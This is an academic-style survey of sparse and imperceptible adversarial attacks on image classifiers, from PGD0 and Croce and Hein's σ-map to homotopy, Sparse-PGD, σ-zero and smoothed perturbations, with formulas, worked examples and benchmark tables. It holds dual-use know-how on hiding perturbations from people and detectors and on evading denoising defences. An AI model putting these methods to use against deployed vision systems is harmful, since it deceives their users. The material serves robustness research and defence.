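A bound of 0.05 allows a change of almost 13 grey levels out of 255. A change that large is a quarter of the existing variation in foliage with a local standard deviation of 0.2, but ten times the existing variation in a patch of sky with a local standard deviation of 0.005. It is also well above the visibility threshold for a patch on a plain background of mid-grey or lighter, though a single pixel may be harder to see.

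Croce and Hein found visible changes in their examples when they used the same bound for every pixel, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. Some changed pixels didn't match the colour of their neighbours, and others were specks on a uniform background.

The combined model does not steer changes away from smooth patches. The attacks choose pixels by their effect on the classifier. Modas and colleagues noticed that SparseFool's changes to animal photographs often gathered around the head. If the influential pixels lie on a smooth patch, the attack changes them anyway.

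A lower bound would hide the changes in the sky, but it would also apply to the foliage, where changes of 13 levels would go unnoticed. Lowering the bound from 13 levels to 3 reduces each pixel's maximum contribution to about a quarter, so the attacker needs roughly four times as many equally influential pixels. The σ-map instead gives each pixel its own bound.

### The homotopy algorithm

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, kept the common bound of 0.05 and looked for a better search. PGD0 needs the number of pixels in advance. Their attack charges a price λ for every changed value and lets the number follow:

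minimize f(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀, with every change at most ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖₀ its L0 size and f a loss that falls as the classifier approaches the wrong answer. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then decides which changes to keep. If s is the change that the step proposes for one colour value, the attack keeps its clipped version when

s² − (clip(s) − s)² > 2λ / L

and resets it to 0 otherwise. L measures how quickly the gradient can change and sets the step size. The left side is the gain from PGD0's projection, for a single value. PGD0 keeps the k largest gains, while this attack keeps every gain above a threshold. In the table of three pixels, a threshold of 0.02 keeps only the second change, and lowering it to 0.01 adds the first.

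A homotopy method solves a series of gradually changing problems, starting each from the previous solution. The attack begins with λ close to the level at which the penalty for any change outweighs its benefit, then lowers λ in stages until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that a small cut in λ could suddenly add many changes, so they limit how many more values each stage may change. When the average change is well below ε, the attack also pauses to enlarge existing changes, since they still have room to grow within that limit.

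The table gives the average number of changed colour values. Every attack in it had a success rate of 100%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy | 72 | 165 | 387 | 2,706 |
| GreedyFool | 116 | 289 | 1,128 | 10,837 |
| SAPF | 352 | 518 | 2,063 | 54,743 |

GreedyFool, an attack by Dong and colleagues, selects pixels with large gradients and then removes the unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues' attack of the same name is a different method. SAPF treats the choice of pixels as an integer programming problem.

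These counts can't be compared directly with CornerSearch's, because a pixel that changes in red, green and blue counts three times. The 72 values on CIFAR-10 occupy at least 24 pixels. SAPF is also at a disadvantage because it has no built-in L-infinity limit. Zhu and colleagues tuned it until its largest change averaged about 0.05, which it achieved by spreading tiny changes over much of the image. On targeted ImageNet attacks, the two methods made nearly the same total change, but the homotopy attack changed only a twentieth as many values, most of them by close to the maximum allowed.

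Homotopy contributed less to the results than the attack's name implies. In a separate targeted test on ImageNet, the full attack changed 2,889 values on average. Without the limit on new values and the enlargement step, it changed 16,343, more than the 13,582 changed by the same optimizer without homotopy, which searched for a single good λ. On CIFAR-10, homotopy alone cut the count from 283 to 223, and the two additions cut it further to 168. The full attack took 517 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 71 for GreedyFool.

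### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most later research on sparse attacks dropped the bound on the size of each change and focused on the number of pixels changed. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) addressed a weakness in PGD0, which resets every pixel outside the chosen k to its original value after each projection. A new pixel can replace a chosen one only if its change in a single step is larger than the change the other has built up over many, so the choice of pixels tends to stop changing. Sparse-PGD stores the locations separately from the changes, as a score for every pixel. It updates all the scores by gradient ascent and alters the k pixels with the highest scores. If the choice stays the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, it draws new random scores.

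Zhong and Liu combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. Under the combined attack, sparse-AutoAttack, an image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for attacks limited to 20 pixels. The last two networks were adversarially trained with L-infinity and L2 attacks.

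| Attack | Ordinary network | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| CornerSearch | 1.2% | 27.8% | 30.4% |
| PGD0 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 0.0% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The attacks of 2018 and 2019 still break ordinary networks, but they make adversarially trained networks look much more robust than they are. SparseFool also does badly here because it has no fixed limit on the number of pixels it changes.

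Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search for the smallest number of changed colour values. Their σ is a smoothing constant and has nothing to do with the σ-map. L0 has no useful gradient, so they replace the count with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum has a gradient everywhere, but it leaves many tiny changes in place, so after every step the attack removes changes below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises whenever the current image fools the classifier. On an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values per image and took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7 values and 232 seconds for the closest competitor.

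The ranking of these attacks depends on whether the limit applies to colour values or to pixels. Cinà and colleagues found σ-zero ahead of Sparse-PGD, PGD0 and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons that fixed the number of colour values an attack could change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) fixed the number of pixels instead. On a standard set of robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero and PGD0 failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack did. A likely reason is that σ-zero counts each colour channel separately, while under a pixel limit, changing a pixel's second and third channels adds nothing to the count. Run lengths also differed, since Cinà and colleagues gave most attacks 1,000 steps and sparse-AutoAttack normally uses 10,000 for each of its member attacks.

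The 2026 paper also introduces an attack, GRS, which has the strongest published results under a pixel limit. Like CornerSearch, it moves pixels to the corners of the colour cube, but it chooses the corner from the signs of the gradient instead of testing all eight. On the robust CIFAR-10 models, this was the best corner in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Because the gradient is often wrong about such large changes, GRS keeps a swap only if the loss actually improves. In 17 of 18 settings, it beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum compute. No independent test has yet confirmed these results.

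None of these attacks limits how much a pixel's value may change, so they again produce the glaring specks seen under the pure L0 model. Software can detect the specks too. In *USAD* (2026), two statistical detectors found Sparse-PGD perturbations of 10 to 100 pixels almost every time.

A few recent attacks do control the size of each pixel's change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines this control with a smoothed L0. Zhong and Liu added an L-infinity bound to Sparse-PGD and confined the changes to a fixed shape, which the attack could place anywhere in the image. On an ImageNet network with 83.0% accuracy, a circle of 208 pixels lowered accuracy to 8.8% when each value could change by up to 64 levels, but only to 44.2% when the limit was 8 levels. With the 8-level limit, a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels lowered it to 2.0%.

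## 2019: bounds from local variation that also protect colour saturation

Croce and Hein wanted the σ-map, the structure map in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, to keep changes off edges that run exactly along the rows or columns of the image, because people easily notice an odd pixel on a straight line. They also wanted changed pixels to become lighter or darker while keeping roughly the same colour. The attack can still change at most k pixels.

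### The bound on one pixel

For each pixel i and colour channel j, the program computes two standard deviations. The first, σˣ, covers the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and the second, σʸ, covers the pixel and its neighbours above and below. The map's value is

σᵢⱼ = √( min(σˣᵢⱼ, σʸᵢⱼ) )

and the attacker may change the original value xᵢⱼ to

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. The attacker sets κ once for the whole image and picks λᵢ separately for each pixel.

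Take a pixel with a red value of 0.6. Its row reads 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and its column 0.4, 0.6, 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.082 across and 0.163 down, so the minimum is 0.082 and σ is about 0.286. With κ = 0.4, red can change by up to 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.6, or about 0.069, which is 17 grey levels out of 255. (This divides by three in the standard deviation. Croce and Hein don't specify the divisor, and dividing by two would give a bound of 0.076.)

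If the column's values were all 0.6 instead, σʸ would be 0 and red could not change, however much the row varied. If the same happens in green and blue, the pixel cannot change.

Taking the minimum protects straight edges. On a vertical border between a dark wall and a bright one, pixel values vary a lot along the row but not along the column, so the bound is 0, whereas Luo and colleagues' distance gives little weight to changes there.

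The square root lets the attacker make larger changes. Standard deviations on this scale are always below 1, so taking the root raises them, and it raises small ones by the largest factor. In the earlier example of sky and foliage, the local standard deviations were 0.005 and 0.2, a ratio of 1 to 40. After the root, the ratio is about 1 to 6. A flat pixel still gets 0. Croce and Hein offer no vision experiment to support the root. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies σ by 1.4, whereas a directly proportional σ would double. Winkler and Süsstrunk measured a factor of 1.7 for white noise, about halfway between the two.

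Multiplying by xᵢⱼ makes the bound proportional to the pixel's own brightness, which roughly agrees with Weber's law in the lighter half of the scale. For darker pixels, people tolerate a larger fractional change, but the map doesn't allow one. A channel at 0 always stays at 0, so a black pixel can't change even in the middle of foliage, and a pure red pixel can't acquire any green or blue.

The three channels of each pixel share one λ, so they all rise or all fall together, and the attacker chooses one number per pixel instead of three.

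The table applies the formula to five pixels, with κ = 0.4 and the simplifying assumption that the sky and the foliage vary equally in both directions. The two edges separate areas with values of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Pixel | σˣ | σʸ | σ | Value | Largest change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Black pixel in foliage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 6 |
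| Bright side of a vertical edge | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bright side of a diagonal edge | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 43 |

On a plain background as bright as the sky, people begin to see a patch when it differs by about five levels. The bound for the sky is slightly higher, at six levels, though a single pixel is harder to see than a patch. Without the square root, the bound would be less than half a level.

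For greyscale images, Croce and Hein use an additive form,

yᵢ = xᵢ + λᵢσᵢ

since there is no saturation to preserve. The pixel in the first example could then change by 0.114 with κ = 0.4. Black pixels can change too, which matters for MNIST, where the background is black. The changes can be large. With κ = 0.8, the value that Croce and Hein use for MNIST, a black pixel that has a white neighbour in both its row and its column can rise by 0.55, more than half the distance from black to white.

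### Which edges the map protects

The map doesn't protect diagonal edges, as the last row of the table shows. On such an edge, a pixel's row and column both cross from dark to bright, so both standard deviations are high, and so is their minimum. The map gives this pixel the largest allowance of the five. The corner of a window frame has the same problem. Turning a photograph by 45 degrees would expose edges that the map protected before.

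Croce and Hein claim only that the map protects edges along the image's axes. To show that such edges need protection, they print an image in which changes along one are plainly visible, although the changed pixels resemble some of their neighbours in colour. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) drop the restriction in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, and write that the map keeps changes away from edges in general. Dutta and Zhang keep the restriction and use horizontal and vertical deviations to decide where to place an adversarial patch.

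Even a vertical edge gets full protection only if the column is perfectly flat. Sensor noise or compression usually leaves some variation in a photograph. If one of the column's three values differs from the other two by one grey level, σ is 0.043, and a pixel at 0.8 can change by 3 or 4 levels.

### When the colour stays the same

Saturation depends only on the ratio between a pixel's smallest and largest channels. Multiplying all three channels by the same factor doesn't change that ratio. For example, scaling a pixel at (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) by 1.1 gives (0.88, 0.44, 0.22), and both have a saturation of 0.75. Raising only the original pixel's red channel to 0.88 increases the saturation to 0.773.

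The map scales all three channels by the same factor only where σ is equal in all three. Suppose red varies much more than the other channels around this pixel, with σ = 0.5 for red and 0.1 for green and blue. With λ = 0.4, the pixel becomes (0.96, 0.416, 0.208) and its saturation rises to 0.783, a larger shift than raising red alone produced. Croce and Hein therefore claim only that saturation stays approximately the same.

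Clipping can also shift the colour. A pixel at (0.95, 0.5, 0.3) scaled by 1.1 would have a red value of 1.045. If the program clips red to 1 and leaves the other two channels at 0.55 and 0.33, the saturation falls from 0.684 to 0.67. Of Croce and Hein's two attacks, σ-CornerSearch clips each channel, while σ-PGD lowers λ until the brightest channel fits, so the factor here would be at most 1.053 and the colour would not shift.

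### σ-CornerSearch

The black-box version needs only one change to CornerSearch. Instead of the eight corners of a colour cube, it tries two colours for each pixel:

(1 + κσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ and (1 − κσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ

These are the lightest and darkest versions that the map permits. A CIFAR-10 image needs 2,048 one-pixel tests instead of 8,192, and a Restricted ImageNet photograph needs about 100,000 instead of 400,000. Sorting and random combination then work as before.

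The allowances affect the ranking of pixels as well as the size of the changes. Each test changes a pixel by the full amount allowed, so a pixel with a tiny allowance barely changes the classifier's scores and ranks low. The search therefore tends to pick pixels in textured areas without an explicit rule to do so.

### The projection in σ-PGD

Like PGD0, the white-box version takes a gradient step and then finds the nearest permitted image. PGD0 can clip red, green and blue separately, but under the σ-map the three channels share one λ, so finding the nearest permitted colour takes slightly more computation.

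For one pixel, write dⱼ = yⱼ − xⱼ for the change that the gradient step proposes in channel j, and aⱼ = σⱼxⱼ for the change that λ = 1 would produce. The projection has to minimize

Σⱼ (dⱼ − λaⱼ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ′ = Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ²

In geometric terms, the permitted colours form a short line segment through the original colour, and λ′ marks the point on the full line closest to the proposed colour. If that point lies beyond the end of the segment, the end itself is the best choice, because the squared distance is a parabola in λ. The segment runs from −κ up to whichever is smaller, κ or the value at which a channel reaches 1:

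λ ≤ min( κ, minⱼ (1/σⱼ)(1/xⱼ − 1) )

The second minimum covers only channels where σⱼ and xⱼ are both above 0. A matching lower limit, at which a channel reaches 0, never applies when κ is 1 or less. If every aⱼ is 0, λ′ is undefined and the pixel keeps its original colour.

With λ* as the clipped value, the pixel's gain is

φ = Σⱼ dⱼ² − Σⱼ (dⱼ − λ*aⱼ)²

As in PGD0, changing the k pixels with the largest gains gives the exact projection. For greyscale images, the problem reduces to PGD0's box projection, with limits of xᵢ ± κσᵢ.

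The table shows four proposals for the pixel at (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), with σ = 0.3 in every channel and κ = 0.4.

| Proposed change (R, G, B) | λ* | Change after projection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06, +0.03, +0.015 | 0.25 | +0.06, +0.03, +0.015 | 0.0047 |
| +0.24, +0.12, +0.06 | 0.40 | +0.096, +0.048, +0.024 | 0.0484 |
| +0.06, 0, −0.06 | 0.14 | +0.034, +0.017, +0.009 | 0.0015 |
| +0.03, −0.06, 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

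The first proposal only brightens the pixel, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The second points in the same direction but goes too far, so the projection shortens it. The third would redden the pixel. The projection keeps only the part that brightens it, which raises blue even though the gradient step would have lowered it. The projection removes the fourth entirely. If these were four pixels of one image and k were 1, only the second would change.

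Because it protects colour, σ-PGD can gain little by changing a pixel if the classifier is sensitive mainly to that pixel's tint, even if the surrounding texture is rough.

### Success rate against number of pixels

σ-PGD fools the classifier more often, but σ-CornerSearch changes fewer pixels. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with up to 100 pixels and κ = 0.4, robust accuracy was 27.6% under σ-PGD and 52.4% under σ-CornerSearch. Given the network's accuracy of 88.38% on unaltered images, those figures imply success rates of about 69% and 41%. On MNIST, with up to 50 pixels and κ = 0.8, the success rates were about 50% and 19%. When Croce and Hein write in their introduction that 50 to 70% of such attacks succeed on standard models, the range matches σ-PGD alone.

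The difference comes from how each attack searches. σ-PGD follows the gradient to maximize the loss and can set each λ anywhere in its range. It always changes all k pixels, even when fewer would be enough. σ-CornerSearch starts with one pixel and adds more only if that fails, so it often changes far fewer than k. But it combines changes it has tested individually and always applies them at full strength, so it can miss combinations that following the gradient would find.

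Croce and Hein found σ-PGD's changes easier to see at the same κ. The attack changes more pixels, and they suspect that it also often moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Suppose that two neighbours have values of 0.60 and 0.62 and that the map allows each to change by 0.05. If the first goes down and the second goes up by the full 0.05, both stay within their bounds, but the difference between them grows sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12. The σ-map doesn't prevent this because it only limits how far each pixel moves from its own original value.

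Lowering κ reduces the problem, but some attacks then fail. Croce and Hein give examples of lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 on MNIST and from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

### Training against the attack

Croce and Hein also used their attacks for adversarial training. For each data set they compared five networks, one with ordinary training and one each trained on L-infinity, L2, L0 and σ-map attacks. They used PGD0 for the L0 training and σ-PGD for the σ-map training. For σ-map training they used a stronger attack than in the later test, with 120 pixels and κ = 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 100 pixels and κ = 0.9 on MNIST.

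The tables give accuracy on unaltered images, followed by robust accuracy on 500 images under four attacks. First CIFAR-10, with κ = 0.4 for the σ-map attacks:

| Training | Unaltered | σ-PGD, 100 pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 100 pixels | PGD0, 10 pixels | CornerSearch, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.38% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| L-infinity | 79.90% | 50.4% | 63.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
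| L2 | 80.44% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| L0 | 82.31% | 34.6% | 58.2% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| σ-map | 76.24% | 62.8% | 67.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

And MNIST, with κ = 0.8:

| Training | Unaltered | σ-PGD, 50 pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 50 pixels | PGD0, 15 pixels | CornerSearch, 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.17% | 49.2% | 80.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| L-infinity | 98.53% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
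| L2 | 98.95% | 80.2% | 89.2% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| L0 | 96.38% | 57.8% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| σ-map | 99.29% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

Training on the σ-map attack gives the best protection against it. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under σ-PGD rises from 27.6% to 62.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images falls by 12 percentage points, to the lowest of the five networks. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images does not fall.

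Training without the σ-map provides much of this protection. L2 training on CIFAR-10 closes more than two thirds of the gap between the ordinary and the σ-trained network under σ-PGD, and it lowers ordinary accuracy by only 8 points. The L2-trained and σ-trained networks differ by 1.6 points under σ-CornerSearch, or eight images out of 500, which is too little to rank them. L-infinity training on MNIST closes almost 90% of the gap under σ-PGD. This makes sense because the σ-map keeps each change fairly small, and the L-infinity and L2 networks were trained on small changes.

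Training against hidden changes doesn't protect a network against glaring ones. The σ-trained CIFAR-10 network is about as vulnerable to unrestricted changes to ten pixels as the ordinary one. L0 training helps only a little against σ-PGD, and on MNIST it lowers robust accuracy under σ-CornerSearch from 80.4% to 73.8%. A defender who expects both kinds of attack would have to train on both, which Croce and Hein did not try.

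The σ-PGD figures are upper limits on robustness, because a better search within the same bounds could break more images. There is reason to expect a better search, because σ-PGD selects its pixels with the same kind of projection as PGD0, and Zhong and Liu later found that PGD0's choice of pixels tends to stop changing. Their comparison covers PGD0 and CornerSearch without the σ-map, and the σ-trained networks of 2019 don't seem to have been tested independently.

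### Are the changes invisible?

Croce and Hein argue this from example images. In the photograph where the pure L0 attack left obvious specks, the σ-map attack changes as many pixels as the attack with a common bound, but its changes are very hard to find. The examples from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet look similar. On MNIST, σ-CornerSearch does not change the solid interior of the strokes or the background far from them.

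The examples show that the map avoids specks on plain backgrounds. But Croce and Hein chose and judged the examples themselves, and they report no test with observers and no similarity scores such as SSIM. They also say that their method significantly improves on Luo and colleagues' attack, but they never ran that attack for comparison.

The most extensive later test measures success rates instead. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) used Croce and Hein's code to run σ-PGD and plain PGD0 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The same paper introduced the version of GreedyFool that Zhu and colleagues later used as a baseline. The table gives the success rates for σ-PGD and PGD0.

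| Test | Pixels allowed | PGD0 | σ-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 20 | 93.73% | 64.78% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100 | 99.44% | 74.33% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100 | 78.79% | 48.13% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 200 | 92.61% | 61.88% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,000 | 64.20% | 5.45% |

The σ-map adds little computing time (3.7 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 3.2), but it makes attacks succeed much less often, especially targeted ones. Even with 4,000 pixels, σ-PGD reached the chosen class for only 25.52% of the ImageNet photographs. One likely reason is that moving an image toward a particular class requires specific colour changes, while σ-PGD can only lighten or darken.

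Dong and colleagues then compared how easily software could detect the altered images. To bring both attacks above 90% success on ImageNet, they let PGD0 change 200 pixels and σ-PGD 1,000. σ-PGD's perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.13, compared with 7.13 for PGD0. A statistical test from steganalysis, the search for data hidden in images, flagged 79.0% of the σ-PGD images and 87.8% of the PGD0 images. A network trained to separate altered images from clean ones was right 94.9% of the time for σ-PGD and 99.9% for PGD0, where guessing would give 50%. The σ-map therefore makes detection slightly harder, but it does little to hide the attack from a detector trained to find it.

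The changes in these images were probably easier to see than those in Croce and Hein's. The largest change in each σ-PGD image averaged 114 grey levels. Under the formula for colour images, σ is never much above 0.7, so changes of that size require a κ of about 0.6 or more, compared with 0.4 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2019. A lower κ would have hidden the changes better and reduced the success rates further. Dong and colleagues didn't ask people to look at the images. They write that it is easy to make perturbations invisible to humans because existing ones are so small, but they also describe SparseFool's unrestricted changes as obvious to a human.

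They object that the σ-map is hand-made and uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours, so it can't take account of what the image shows. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, add that neither this map nor Luo and colleagues' explicitly models texture, edges, brightness contrast or the eye's sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns. This is partly too harsh on the σ-map, which protects edges in two directions and scales its bounds with brightness. The criticism is right about texture, because three pixels in a row aren't enough to distinguish a regular pattern from noise.

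Attacks on systems other than classifiers have since used weights based on local variance. *IOI* (2024), an attack on software that scores image and video quality, cites Croce and Hein as a forerunner of its own map, which divides local variance by local brightness.

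## 2019 to 2020: making the noise as smooth as the image beneath it

Croce and Hein suspected that σ-PGD's changes were easier to see partly because neighbouring pixels often changed in opposite directions. Limiting how much each pixel changes can't prevent this, so several attacks from 2019 onward control how the change varies from one pixel to the next.

### Small noise and smooth noise

Suppose a structure map allows a change of 3 grey levels in a patch of sky. An attacker who changes successive pixels by +3, −3, +3 and −3 stays within that limit but covers the sky with faint grain. Raising every pixel in the patch by 10 levels is a larger change, but it is smooth, so the sky only gets slightly lighter.

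The variance-weighted distance of 2018 and the σ-map both control the size of the noise. So does *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020), which runs an edge detector over the image and makes each pixel's limit proportional to the edge strength there. Smooth regions get low limits, but the noise can still be arbitrarily rough within those limits.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, control smoothness but ignore the image. Their attack uses DeepFool to find the nearest point xₚ on the decision boundary and the boundary's normal w. It blurs w with a Gaussian filter g and moves the image in the blurred direction until it reaches the boundary:

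r = [ wᵀ(xₚ − x) / wᵀ(g∗w) ] · (g∗w)

Here r is the perturbation and ∗ stands for blurring. A stronger blur leaves less of w, so the denominator shrinks and the perturbation has to grow. With a blur of two pixels, the average perturbation was 1.1 to 2.3 times as large as DeepFool's on ImageNet and about eight times as large on CIFAR-10. With a blur of 32.8 pixels, about the width of a CIFAR-10 image, the attack did little more than add a constant to each colour channel, but it still fooled the networks on half the images.

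Smooth noise gets past defences that remove grainy noise. On a CIFAR-10 network protected by a denoiser, DeepFool succeeded on 11.2% of images and SmoothFool, with a blur of five pixels, succeeded on 66.2%, though SmoothFool's perturbations were also larger. Dabouei and colleagues suggest that smooth noise can pass for a natural effect such as a shadow. But a fixed filter blurs across object boundaries, so a change meant for a face also alters the wall behind it.

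### A graph of similar neighbours

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, smooth the noise only where the image itself is smooth. They treat the pixels as points in a graph and give each pair of pixels i and j a weight:

wᵢⱼ = k_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · k_s(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The factor k_f falls as the colours xᵢ and xⱼ become less alike. The factor k_s depends on the positions pᵢ and pⱼ and is typically zero except for nearest neighbours. Two adjacent sky pixels therefore have a high weight, while a sky pixel and the roof pixel next to it have a low one.

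Given a rough perturbation z, the smoothing operator finds the perturbation r that minimizes

(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ (r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

where r̂ᵢ = rᵢ/√dᵢ and dᵢ is the sum of pixel i's weights. The first sum penalizes differences between similar neighbours, and the second keeps r close to z. The parameter α sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues use 0.95 on MNIST and 0.997 on ImageNet, so smoothness dominates.

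The minimum has an exact formula:

r = (1 − α)(I − αW̃)⁻¹ z, with W̃ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ)

I is the identity matrix. Finally, the operator divides each rᵢ by the value this formula gives at pixel i when z is 1 everywhere, so it leaves a constant change unaltered.

### Five pixels and one edge

For example, a row of five grey pixels has three on a dark wall and two on a bright one. The weight is 1 between neighbours of equal brightness and 0.01 between the two pixels on either side of the edge, and α is 0.95. Changes to the pixels are measured in grey levels.

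| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Proposed change | +9 | −3 | +6 | −8 | +2 |
| After smoothing | +3.1 | +2.7 | +2.9 | −2.7 | −2.4 |
| After smoothing, if all five pixels were 0.2 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

On the dark wall, the proposed changes differ by up to 12 levels between neighboring pixels, and the smoothed ones by less than half a level. The same happens on the bright wall. At the edge, though, the smoothed change still drops by more than 5 levels, from slightly lightening the dark wall to slightly darkening the bright one, because the low weight barely penalizes a jump there. In a row without an edge, the same proposal largely cancels out when smoothed.

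The operator doesn't limit the size of the noise. If the proposed changes double, so do the smoothed ones.

It also doesn't distinguish every texture from a flat area. With this nearest-neighbour graph, a row that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same result as the flat row, because all four of its weights are equally low and dividing by √(dᵢdⱼ) cancels their common size. In less regular texture, the weights differ, which lets the noise vary more.

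### Putting the smoothing into the attack

The simplest method is to smooth the gradient before every step of an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues did this with PGD2, a version of PGD that measures size in L2, and called the result qPGD2, where q stands for "quick and dirty". However, the smoothed step may point well away from the gradient. If the proposed changes in the table were the gradient, a smoothed step would raise the loss only about 62% as much as an unsmoothed step of the same L2 length.

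Their main attack, sC&W, builds on the L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, known as C&W after its authors, Carlini and Wagner. C&W minimizes the squared size of the perturbation plus a loss, which reaches zero once a wrong class outscores the correct one by a chosen margin. In sC&W, the attacker optimizes the rough perturbation z, but the classifier only ever receives the smoothed version ŝ(z):

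minimize over z: λ‖ŝ(z)‖² + loss(clip(x + ŝ(z)))

The attack starts with z = 0. In each round it smooths z, adds the result to the image, computes the gradient, passes it back through the smoothing, and updates z. It keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds, then tries other values of λ.

The smoothing operator spreads a change over a whole region at once. Zhang and colleagues also considered adding a penalty for differences between similar neighbours, but each pixel is linked only to nearby ones, so a change would spread across a large region very slowly, and each step would require a full pass through the network. The program can invert the operator's matrix in advance on MNIST, but on ImageNet it solves the equations approximately in each round, which raised the average time per photograph from 47 to 205 seconds.

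The constraint r = ŝ(z), which they call hard, does not strictly exclude any perturbation, because the operator is invertible when α is below 1 and a sufficiently rough z can produce any r. In practice, a search that starts from zero is unlikely to reach such a z. For the smoothed perturbation to differ by 10 levels between two equal, otherwise isolated pixels, z would have to differ by 390 levels with α = 0.95 and by more than 6,600 with α = 0.997.

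### Success rates and distortions

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on a small MNIST network and on two ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and then the average L2 size of the successful perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | ImageNet, ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89%, 5.02 | 97%, 5.92 | 92%, 8.20 |
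| Iterative FGSM | 100%, 2.69 | 100%, 5.54 | 99%, 7.58 |
| PGD2 | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| C&W | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| qPGD2 | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| sC&W | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

A perturbation of the same L2 size changes each pixel much more in a small image. InceptionV3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and sC&W's L2 size of 3.00, spread evenly over one, comes to about 1.5 grey levels per colour value. On MNIST, where images are 28 × 28 pixels, its 1.97 spread the same way comes to about 18 grey levels per pixel.

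Smoothing reduced C&W's distortion by 21 to 39% and hardly affected its success rate. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected the extra constraint to make the attack worse, and they concluded that smoothness "comes for free". More likely, C&W's search stopped well short of the smallest perturbation. Requiring smoothness can't make the smallest possible perturbation any smaller, and PGD2, which ignores smoothness, needed the least distortion on all three networks. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that C&W's optimizer handles the L2 penalty badly.

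They also argue that the quick version, qPGD2, ruins the attack. On MNIST its distortion was nearly double that of PGD2, but on ImageNet it needed less distortion than sC&W and succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points less often. Their better evidence is individual photographs in which qPGD2's perturbation became large enough to see.

To estimate visibility, they used most apparent distortion (MAD), a computed score that had agreed best with human judgements in an earlier comparison of fifteen measures. sC&W scored better than C&W on 93% of the ImageNet photographs. They don't report the same comparison with PGD2 over the whole set. Smoothing clearly improves C&W, but sC&W might not look better than an unsmoothed attack with 40% less distortion.

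Against adversarially trained networks, sC&W succeeded more often than C&W on MNIST (99% of images versus 93%) but less often on ImageNet (75% versus 95%).

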